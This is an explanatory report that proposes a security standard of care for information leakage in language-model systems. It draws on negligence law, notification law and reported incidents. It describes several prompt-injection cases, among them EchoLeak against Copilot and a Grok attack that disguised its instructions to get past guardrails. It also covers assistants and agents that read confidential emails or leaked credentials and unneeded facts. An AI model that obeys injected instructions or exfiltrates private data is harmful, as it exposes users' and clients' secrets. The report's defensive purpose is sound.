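# A security standard of care for information leakage in systems built on large language models

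## What a standard of care is and how language-model systems leak information

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it is given. Firms usually connect it to document stores, email, databases and other software. The model, these connections and the records it keeps make up a language-model system. Information leakage happens when information in the system reaches a person, program or store that is not allowed to have it under the system's own rules. Attackers cause some leaks, but others come from software faults, forgotten log files and employees' ordinary questions.

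After a leak, the firm that ran the system, the customer whose information got out and any court that hears the dispute must all consider whether the firm did enough to prevent it. Negligence law judges this by the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or firm in the circumstances. Judges have little to measure a firm's conduct against when the technology is new. They could get help from a voluntary technical standard, which is a published set of requirements or guidance that nobody must follow unless a law, contract or court gives it force. How much such a standard could help with leakage depends on how courts judge care and on where in a system the leaks occur.

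### How courts judge care

Negligence is the branch of civil law under which someone harmed by another's carelessness can claim compensation. The Supreme Court of Canada, as quoted on the UBC Wiki, requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's behaviour breached the standard of care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage in fact and in law. American courts require much the same. According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a student outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, the claimant bears the burden of proof, while the judge generally decides whether a duty exists and what standard applies. The default standard is the care a reasonable and prudent person would take in the same or similar circumstances. For someone doing a job, it is the care a reasonable professional would take, according to *Negligence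 Torts*, a textbook chapter from VCU Pressbooks.

A leak does not by itself prove negligence. A firm can leak a customer's file and still win in court if it took the care a reasonable firm would have. A careless firm can also win if nobody can show that its carelessness caused the loss.

The easiest way to judge care is to look at what others in the trade do. Judge Learned Hand (1932), writing for a US federal appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper*, set limits on that method. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after receiving the morning forecast or its equivalent, but these two tugs sailed on. Their only radio receivers were the masters' private sets, which did not work. The tug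 owner could point out that the trade had no general custom of carrying receivers, since only one tug line supplied them.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". It mattered that a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. The ruling did not strictly need so broad a principle, because some tugs had sets and some did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. Later courts still adopted it. Go Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper*, a list of decisions citing the ruling, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. Similarly, if an operator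 of a language-model system fails to check for a leak, it is relevant that other operators don't check either, but that may not be enough to avoid liability.

Hand supplied another method fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted her lines carelessly. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard he would have found the leak, and tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat. Was her owner careless in leaving her unattended? Hand went through the earlier decisions, found no general rule, and explained why there could be none. The owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she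 does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the chance of that harm. The owner of the *Anna C* had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The holding was narrow: in a crowded wartime harbour, a barge needed someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. For the night hours the Second Circuit left open the possibility that custom should control, so the formula did not push custom aside.

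Here is how the formula might apply to a leak, with invented figures. A firm runs one document assistant for many clients. It estimates a 2% chance each year that one client's file will turn up in an answer to another client, at a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A permission check on every file search would cost $6,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of these leaks, which is worth $15,000, so a firm that leaves the check out has been careless. Paying a lawyer to read every answer before it goes out would cost $90,000 and could save at most the remaining $5,000. The formula does not require that. (Hand compared B with the whole of P × L. Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the example counts only that part.)

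Real cases are harder because no one gives the court a figure for P. A firm may not know how often its assistant mixes up two clients' files until someone tests it, and the value of a trade secret is open to argument.

### What a standard can do and what takes a statute

Unlike statutes, which legislatures write, standards come from standardising bodies, many of them private, through committees and public comment. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification adopted by a recognised body for repeated or continuous use, "with which compliance is not compulsory". The US International Trade Administration describes a voluntary code of practice, under World Trade Organization rules, by which these bodies publish their work programmes at least every six months and allow 60 days for comments before they adopt a standard.

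A statute binds everyone within its scope, while a standard binds a firm that has promised to follow it, usually in a contract. A standard can require permission checks, tests, records and a named person in charge. Only a statute can forbid a firm to collect certain information, give people a right to see or delete what it holds, or settle when the police or an opponent in court may demand it. A privacy statute, for example, governs when and why firms may use personal data and gives people rights and remedies. Regulators and courts enforce statutes, and some statutes let the people affected sue. Auditors can enforce a standard by refusing a certificate, and customers can do so by leaving or suing for breach of contract.

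The line is less clear in practice. Standards have "clear legal effects, despite their voluntary nature", according to ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), a discussion paper from an environmental group that follows standard-setting. Its main example is the *James Elliott* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards (those the European Commission requests to support legislation) as part of EU law. Standards can also have legal effects through negligence law, where a court can treat a published standard as evidence of what a reasonable firm does, and through US data laws that require "reasonable security". But by the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, a firm that follows a weak standard could still lose in court. Complying with a rule written for another purpose does not help either. The radio statute of the time required a transmitter for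 calling help, and Hand found that it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver.

For the standard to work, a firm has to show that it met it. Assurance is evidence, gathered by stated methods and open to checking, that a system does what its makers claim. For example, the results of 10,000 test questions would be assurance if the firm also published how it chose and scored the questions and let an outsider rerun them. A brochure's promise that the assistant keeps clients' information separate is not assurance, because it offers no evidence. A court could also use the test evidence to estimate P.

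### One document's path through a system

A boundary is a point in a system where information should stop or be checked, such as between two users, between two clients' files, or between a model and an outside tool. A memo at a law firm can illustrate where the boundaries lie. The firm's client, a manufacturer, is publicly demanding $9 million in a patent dispute, but the memo records that it would accept $4 million. The firm has a document assistant built on a language model.

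If the firm or its supplier trains a model on the memo, the model may later reproduce passages from it, and another user could receive the sentence containing the $4 million figure. Researchers call this ability to reproduce training data memorisation and measure it in several ways. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, argue that the danger is small in a model's first training, when a rare passage appears only a few times among a vast number of others. They consider it real in fine-tuning, where developers train the model further, going over a small collection repeatedly. A firm adapting a model to its own files would be fine-tuning.

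More often a lawyer pastes the memo into a prompt, the text sent to the model. If the lawyer is using a public chat service that the firm has not approved, this sends the memo outside the firm, and the service may keep a copy. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes nearly the same case, with a customer's emails instead of a memo. Prompts also contain hidden instructions from the developer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to assume that users can recover these instructions, so they should not contain passwords or client secrets.

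The assistant may also fetch the memo itself. In retrieval, the system searches a document store and copies the passages it finds into the prompt. If the search ignores permissions, the memo can end up in an answer to a lawyer who works for a different client and has no right to see it. A broad question can cause this leak even without an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model treats it as instructions. For example, the other side's lawyers could send a document containing a hidden instruction to include any settlement figures in the assistant's summary.

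Tool calls carry information out of the system. A tool is an outside program that the model can operate, such as web search or email. An assistant looking up comparable settlements might put the client's name and the $4 million into a search query, which would give both to the search company. Mireshghallah and Li describe a worse case, in which a malicious user tricked a coding assistant with broad database access into copying private records into a support ticket.

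In these systems, memory means notes the assistant keeps from one session to the next. A note that the client would accept $4 million could resurface months later in work on another matter, and the lawyer may not know the note exists. A survey of agent memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026), reports an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently and without the user's authorisation.

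Logs record prompts, retrieved passages and answers so that engineers can trace faults. They may hold a second copy of the memo, where engineers can read it and the firm's rules about client files may not apply. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in January 2025 security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with over a million log lines that included chat histories and secret keys. Some logs are still needed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping enough to establish who asked what and which sources the system opened, and protecting the logs against leaks.

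The output is the last place where information can leak. The assistant might include the $4 million in a draft letter to the other side, or a lawyer might share a link to the conversation with someone outside the firm. A filter on outgoing text might catch a credit card number, which has a fixed format, but it would have trouble identifying this particular sum as secret.

A precaution at one of these points does little to prevent leaks at the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort weaknesses into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. They note that a defence against memorisation will not stop a search from returning too much, and that access controls on the search will not protect a secret written into the hidden instructions. They conclude that developers should evaluate privacy across the whole system. A leakage standard that tested only the output would leave most of these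 stages unchecked.

The memo contains hardly any personal data, so a privacy statute would barely apply to it. Yet knowing the gap between $4 million and $9 million would be worth a great deal to the other side. A trade secret also loses its value once a competitor has read it. Leakage therefore has to cover business secrets and client files as well as personal data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include proprietary documents and credentials under confidentiality, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists contracts, source code and passwords alongside health records. The same faults expose both kinds of information. A search that ignores permissions, for example, will return a medical file as readily as a settlement memo.

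### Where the research has gone

Mireshghallah and Li divide incidents involving personal data into five categories. They counted how many of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, dealt with each category.

| Category | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | A model reproduces material from its training data | 48.4% |
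| Direct chat leakage | Conversations get out through a provider's breach, its terms of use or a legal demand | 43.6% |
| Indirect attribute inference | Someone uses a model to work out facts about a person, such as a location from a photograph | 5.8% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An assistant passes on conversations or retrieved files through its answers or tools | 2.0% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | Someone uses a model to gather scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

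The first two categories account for 92% of the papers. Only about 26 papers in ten years fall under indirect chat and context leakage, which covers retrieval, tools and memory, and so most of the memo's path. The language model GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and its labels matched a human reader's on 96% of a sample of 50.

The count starts in 2016, years before firms were connecting language models to their files, so older topics had more time to accumulate papers. The sample also included only papers about privacy, and may have missed prompt-injection work presented as security research. In addition, a count of papers measures research effort rather than harm. Even so, anyone writing a leakage standard will probably find the fewest established tests for the tasks that make up most of a document assistant's work.

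Some parts of the taxonomy are not leakage. A person who asks a model to guess where a public photograph was taken may invade someone's privacy, but no information crosses a boundary the system was supposed to keep. The same is true when a provider trains on conversations because its terms allow it. Whether these practices should be allowed is a matter for privacy statutes.

### Boundary erosion

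Some leaks result from boundary erosion, the gradual weakening of a boundary through added connections, wider permissions, stored memory or repeated small disclosures, often with no single breach. This is a working definition, because the phrase has no settled meaning in security. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the phrase instead for one of the ways machine-learning software becomes expensive to maintain. A more recent review, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), still lists it among problems of design and architecture.

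The evidence for the security sense is recent and uneven, and it is strongest for added connections. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 simulated tasks, 147 of them legal and 138 corporate, in which several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) worked together. Each task had a protected fact and rules about who could have it. They ran the tasks first with two agents, then with four to ten in various arrangements, without changing the permissions. With no attacker present, the protected fact reached an added agent in 35.3% of tasks when seven agents worked under one coordinator, and in 49.9% when the seven formed a hierarchy. The figure for two agents was necessarily zero, because there were no added agents to reach.

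The extra agents barely raised the share of tasks in which the fact reached anyone unauthorised, from 84.3% to at most 86.0%. The systems were already leaking, and the additions mostly increased the number of recipients. The number of agents did not explain the leaks, since four agents in a peer-to-peer arrangement leaked to newcomers about as often as ten.

The same experiments give less support to the idea that small disclosures add up. About 60% of first disclosures in the agents' own messages, logs and outputs came in the first three turns of a conversation, and fewer came in the next seventeen. Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked 179,098 cases to see whether an observer could piece together the protected fact from material that did not disclose it, and confirmed no case where this was possible. Results might differ for other tasks or longer periods.

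An assistant that uses its memory of earlier sessions may lead users to disclose more about themselves. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census records, who talked to a support assistant across 80 sessions. The assistant always kept a record, but it consulted that record while talking in only half of the conditions. A model then tried to infer the users' attributes from the record. By the later sessions, it got more of them right where the assistant had used its memory, and the gap generally grew. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes the user does shift work, and the user goes along with it and adds a detail, which goes into the record. Users' opening messages revealed attributes at nearly the same rate with and without memory, but after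 the assistant had replied, 18.5% of messages revealed attributes with memory and 12.1% without.

In that experiment, the record accumulated more personal information, so a later leak would expose more, even though nobody attacked the system and nothing left it. A short instruction telling the assistant not to state or presuppose personal attributes unless the user raised them reduced the inferences to about the no-memory level and kept most of the gain in quality. However, the users were language models, and the pilot with real people had only eight participants.

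Erosion makes it hard for a court to determine when the firm fell below the standard of care, because each new connection may look reasonable when someone adds it. Similarly, five more barges had at some point tied up outside the *Anna C*, and nobody strengthened its lines to the pier. For software, a standard could require a firm to review who can see what each time it adds an agent, a tool or a memory. That review costs little compared with the losses in the earlier example, and it leaves a dated record that a court can examine.

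## Three leaks from working systems and whether notification law applied

People whose information has leaked need to know while they can still change a password or warn a client. Notification laws require firms to tell them, or to tell a regulator or investors, but only under certain conditions. The usual case for these laws is a thief who copies a customer database. Recent leaks from language-model systems have been harder to classify because some had no known victim or no attacker, and others happened at suppliers that customers may never have heard of.

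### When a firm must notify

All fifty US states have breach-notification laws. Under California's, a firm must notify residents when it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. The law defines that information narrowly, as a name together with a listed item, such as a Social Security number, medical information, or a bank account number with its access code. A username or email address also counts if the password is acquired with it. New York's law covers unauthorised access as well as acquisition, and some states excuse a firm from notifying if it investigates and finds harm unlikely.

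The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a name in a work email. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Article 33 puts the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must tell the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell them too. The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those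 it need not report.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule in 2023 to inform investors. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Incidents include unauthorised events that jeopardise information, personal or not, on systems the company owns or uses, which can include a supplier's servers.

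These rules would treat four possible leaks from a law firm's document assistant very differently:

| What leaks | State breach laws | GDPR | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $4 million figure from the settlement memo | No duty, because it is not listed information | Usually no duty to report, because the loss falls on a company | Only if a listed company suffers a material loss |
| Names and email addresses of 100 users | No duty in most states | A breach, which the controller must report unless risk is unlikely | Hardly ever material |
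| An employee's username and password | Duty in California and many other states | A breach, possibly with high risk | Depends on what the password opens |
| Nothing yet, but the assistant has a serious flaw | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The memo's leak would harm the client most, but these laws would probably not require anyone to report it. The client would have to rely on its contract with the firm and on lawyers' professional rules.

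### Outside text that made assistants send data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software that can draw on a user's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI system, meaning an attack required no action by the victim. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

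EchoLeak was a case of prompt injection, which the software-security foundation OWASP ranks first among risks to language-model applications. Reddy and Gujral explain in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send internal data out of the company. The attack got past several safeguards in succession. Two boundaries failed: Copilot took instructions from an outsider's text, and it could send private material to an outside address. The software developer Simon Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Willison (2025) argued that any system is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a route for sending data out.

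According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. If so, no duty to notify arose. That duty arises under state laws only if someone acquired or accessed the information, under the GDPR only if a breach led to disclosure or another listed harm, and under the SEC's rule only if an event occurred, not merely a flaw that could lead to one.

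For about four months, Microsoft knew of a serious weakness that these laws gave its customers no right to hear about. Vendors have a good reason to keep quiet before a fix is ready, because a warning can show attackers where to look. But a customer with very sensitive files might have preferred to switch Copilot off until May. The finding that nobody was harmed also depends on the vendor's records. A vendor that doesn't log what its assistant read and where it sent data could truthfully say it knows of no victim, even after a theft.

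Similar attacks were still working in August 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes one that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, devised against Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. A web page could make Grok send a user's chats and other personal information to an attacker. The researchers believe Grok's safeguards missed the instructions because they checked the page only as it arrived, with the instructions still disguised. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but the assistant was still leaking data when the article was published. Earlier the same week, another researcher had shown Copilot sending out a password after a hidden input.

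If an attacker used the Grok flaw on someone in Europe, the stolen chats would be personal data and the GDPR would apply. For an American user, most state notification laws would apply only if the chats contained a type of data listed in the law, such as a medical detail alongside the user's name. In California, a stolen password would count only if the thief also got the username or email address.

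### An assistant that read emails marked confidential

Copilot has also leaked without an attacker. A company can label an email confidential and set data-loss-prevention policies that stop software from handling labelled material. In January 2026 a code error led Copilot's chat to summarise such emails anyway. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft as saying, in service notice CW1226324, that labelled messages "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat". The error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. It did not affect inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, and a fix followed in February.

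In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson argued that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and said the user had written the emails. The company conceded that Copilot should have excluded them and said it had sent a configuration update to customers worldwide. But according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), the error "led to privacy breaches". The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

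The two accounts use different tests. Microsoft considered whether any new person saw the emails, but the customers' labels were meant to keep a program from reading them. Copilot read them anyway, so they leaked even if only their authors saw the summaries. The error could also have made a later leak more likely. Suppose a lawyer had emailed the settlement memo with a confidential label. Copilot might have put the $4 million figure into an unlabeled summary, which the lawyer could then have pasted into a letter to the other side. TechRadar adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads, including other people's messages.

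If Microsoft's account is right, no state breach law applied, because no unauthorised person obtained any data. The GDPR is less clear, because an employer that had forbidden Copilot to read labelled emails could call the reading unauthorised access to the personal data in them. Even then, the employer would probably not have to report the breach if only the email's author saw the summary, because the risk to anyone would be small. It would still have to record the breach, so it would need to know which emails Copilot had read. The SEC's rule can cover accidents, but a summary shown to the email's own author would hardly matter to investors.

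### Stolen prompts at the companies that run the models

A firm that builds an assistant often pays an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers, to process the assistant's prompts. The firm may reach the provider through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. Some providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they won't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Customers can't easily check whether a provider keeps this promise.

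Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, announced that the industrial-security company Dragos had planted bait in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings. The bait consisted of canaries, made-up records whose later appearance reveals a leak. Each prompt, sent between July and November 2026, carried its own web link and fake credentials. Some of the credentials were Amazon cloud keys that opened empty accounts with full logging, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each key appeared in only one place, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt, and Dragos could tell which model, route and privacy setting the prompt had used.

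The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to the provider with the largest breach during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The thief took all of them and tried some within hours, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the keys were in requests the provider rejected before any model ran, and Dragos inferred that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting.

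Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers offer access to models, some sellers listed the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Some of the traffic came through another company's router, which forwarded requests to the marketplace without telling customers.

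A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. A fetched link proves that software read at least part of the prompt, but not that anyone stored it. Stronger evidence of storage came 24 days after one prompt was sent, when someone posted its link in a workplace chat and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, although a stored list of links would also explain the posting.

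At least one company did keep such a list. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the affected requests included zero-retention ones. MiniMax disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. It said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

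The promise of zero retention therefore covers less than a customer might assume. It cannot stop a thief who copies prompts as they arrive. It binds only the company that made it, and a prompt may pass through several others. A provider's security logs may also keep parts of a prompt that its main systems delete. Opting out of training does not necessarily prevent storage either. On OpenRouter, the account setting for this excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows those that store them.

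The study has limits as a measure of risk. A canary detects a thief only if the thief uses it, so someone who read prompts for business secrets would have gone unnoticed. In the largest breach, the thief took every test request during certain periods and perhaps none at other times, so the average of about one key per 10,000 prompts, based on a couple of hundred keys, is a poor guide to the risk at any given time. Dragos did not name the three providers, so outsiders cannot easily check its findings, and it inferred where the largest theft happened.

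Together AI, an inference provider, disclosed on 21 November that an intruder had downloaded samples of customer prompts, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had kept the samples for software testing, which it says it was authorised to do. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for the private store into a public code repository.

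OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the connections through which providers offer particular models), some as a precaution. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found.

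### Who had to be told about the stolen prompts

The stolen bait triggered no duty under the breach laws because the fake credentials concerned no real person. However, Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Whether the law required notice of those depends on what they contained, and a provider that honours zero retention has no copy to check. It could know that a thief took every request for an hour without knowing whether any included a Social Security number. California's law also refers to information that a business "maintains", and a provider that doesn't store requests could argue that this term doesn't cover them.

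The GDPR deals with part of this problem. A processor must tell the controller about any personal data breach, whatever the level of risk, and the controller is more likely to know what data it sent. But the notice may have to pass through several companies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a breach at one supplier that exposed chats from another company's assistant. An employee whose details were in such a chat might have to wait for the supplier to tell the assistant's maker, and for the maker to tell the employer. Each company's duty also begins only when it becomes aware of the breach, and the three providers in Dragos's study had not noticed the thefts.

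Whether notification law applies also depends on what was taken. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion in November with no known link to Dragos's three. The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some account details for about 100 users. Names and email addresses alone fall outside California's definition but are personal data under the GDPR. The intruder also retrieved chat histories from 18 AI agents, which could contain almost anything. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. If so, NEAR AI might never be able to say exactly what the intruder saw.

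Notification laws are poorly suited to cases where a provider breaks a promise to delete data but nobody steals it. A provider that stores a prompt against the customer's instructions had permission to receive it, so a state breach law may not apply. Under the GDPR, the storage may be unlawful without being a breach of security. The customer would probably have to sue for breach of contract or rely on laws against deceptive business claims.

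If a thief found the settlement memo among the stolen prompts, the SEC's rule might require a listed manufacturer to disclose a material loss. But the disclosure would go to investors, and the manufacturer would first have to learn of the theft. Some suppliers have given broader warnings than these laws require. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke leaked passwords and keys.

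### What a standard could have required

For EchoLeak and the August attacks, a standard could have required testing the whole path from outside text to outgoing data. A tester would plant canaries in a test account's private files, have the assistant read hostile emails and web pages, and check every outgoing channel for the canaries. Testing each safeguard separately would not be enough, because EchoLeak got past several in succession. Even a full test covers only the tricks the testers think of, and the Grok attack used a disguise that Grok's safeguards did not detect. A stronger requirement, based on Willison's argument, would prevent an assistant that has read outside text from sending private data to a new address without a person's approval. That would make the assistant slower and less useful for some work, so the standard might apply this requirement only to sensitive files.

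The standard could also set a deadline for fixing a reported flaw, after which the vendor must disable the affected feature or warn customers. With such a deadline, Grok's users would not have depended on a news story published two months after the flaw was reported. A vendor that claims there were no victims should have to base that claim on records of what the assistant opened and where it sent data.

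Microsoft could have tested for the confidential-email error more simply, by putting labelled messages in every mail folder and asking Copilot to summarise them after each software change. Testing only the inbox would have missed the error, which affected Sent Items and Drafts. The assistant should also record which labelled messages it opened and for whom, without copying their contents. With that record, an employer could have identified the affected emails and decided for itself whether the GDPR applied.

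A standard could require suppliers to prove deletion, although nobody can prove by testing from outside that no copy exists. If a canary turns up later, it can show that a provider kept or lost the prompt, but its absence shows very little. The evidence would therefore have to include a list of every company that receives the prompt, an inspection of their storage and security logs, and repeated canary tests of the kind OpenRouter is now adapting. Test samples like Together AI's would also need a deletion date. A court may order a provider to keep data it promised to delete, so the promise should state that exception.

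Providers also need a record that remains after they delete the text of requests. For each request, they could keep the time, the customer's account and the route. After a theft, a provider could notify every customer whose requests passed through the affected system while the theft was happening, and those customers could work out what they had sent. The standard could require this notice for any confidential information, including business secrets.

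Deletion would not have helped customers whose requests the thief copied on arrival. Their providers needed to detect the theft and could have sent canaries through their own systems, as Dragos did. In some cases the thief tried the stolen keys within hours, so a provider watching for their use could have had its first warning the same day.

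## Two experiments that measure leakage across internal boundaries

An operator that wants to show it took reasonable care needs test results, and how useful they are depends on where and how often the tester looked. Many tests examine only the system's final answer, but two research groups looked inside the system. One read the messages that AI agents send each other while they work, and the other searched the memory, files and saved conversations of models running on a user's own computer. Both found leaks that a person reading the answers would not have noticed.

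### Leaks in messages between agents

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, built 1,000 office tasks, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a store of confidential facts, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. Two specialists rated each fact, which counted as necessary only if both thought the task probably required it. An agent booking a follow-up appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak if an unnecessary fact appeared in a place they were monitoring.

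The researchers used five models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each model did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator passing work to a second agent. Half the tasks involved no attacker. The researchers dropped 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, which left 4,979 runs, each covering both arrangements.

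The software can monitor seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, what the tools return, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. Only final outputs, messages and shared memory were measured in every run. The software checked for leaks by looking first for canaries, then for patterns such as Social Security numbers. Finally, a language model acting as a judge decided whether a passage gave away a fact in other words. The judge accounted for 82% of the leaks found, because agents usually paraphrased, for example by writing that a balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of giving the figure. A test that relied on canaries would have missed most of these leaks, though canaries work well for catching a thief who copies whole prompts.

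| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three places, two agents | 68.9% |

The paper also gives an "internal" leakage rate of 57.8%, which is the simple average of the rates for messages and shared memory, but 68.8% of runs leaked through at least one of those two channels. Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through messages or the output, so checking memory as well revealed no additional leaking runs.

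In 41.7% of all runs, the output was clean but a message or the memory leaked. This is another headline figure, but it is wrongly presented as the share of violations that tests of outputs alone miss. Of the runs that leaked at all, such tests would miss about 60%. An operator might care more that 57% of the runs that would have passed an output test had leaked internally.

Suppose a law firm's coordinator agent sends a second agent the whole settlement memo just to check a filing date. The second agent returns the date, which is all the lawyer sees. But the client's willingness to accept $4 million is now in a message between the two agents, and perhaps in a log or in the records of the company that runs the second agent.

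Filtering the output can make a test that checks only outputs even more misleading. On a smaller set of tasks without attackers, outputs leaked in 48% of runs and internal channels in 31%. A filter on the final output cut output leakage to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. An operator who installed that filter and tested only outputs would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. A prototype that filtered messages and memory reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 tasks. It also lowered the task success rate from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the facts it removed.

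Other channels may be no safer. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unnecessary confidential facts to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, and leaked such facts through logs even more often. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an experiment on live shopping sites in which web agents overshared through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text.

The attackers made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, slightly above the overall rate of 68.8%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four frameworks, the software that developers use to connect agents, and found message leakage of 28% to 35% in a small sample without attacks. They attribute these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but the 69.3% rate also comes from runs without attackers, so the tasks or the set-up must have differed.

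The choice of framework can matter far more than that sample suggests. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of the same tasks with one model in eight frameworks. The leakage rate ranged from 0.29% in Google ADK to 43.38% in AutoGen, and user-facing outputs again leaked much less than most internal channels. Newer models did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added agents to one framework, the protected fact reached an added agent in 9% to 12% of tasks with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but in 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. A standard therefore has to require operators to test the model and framework together, rather than the model alone, and to test again after replacing either.

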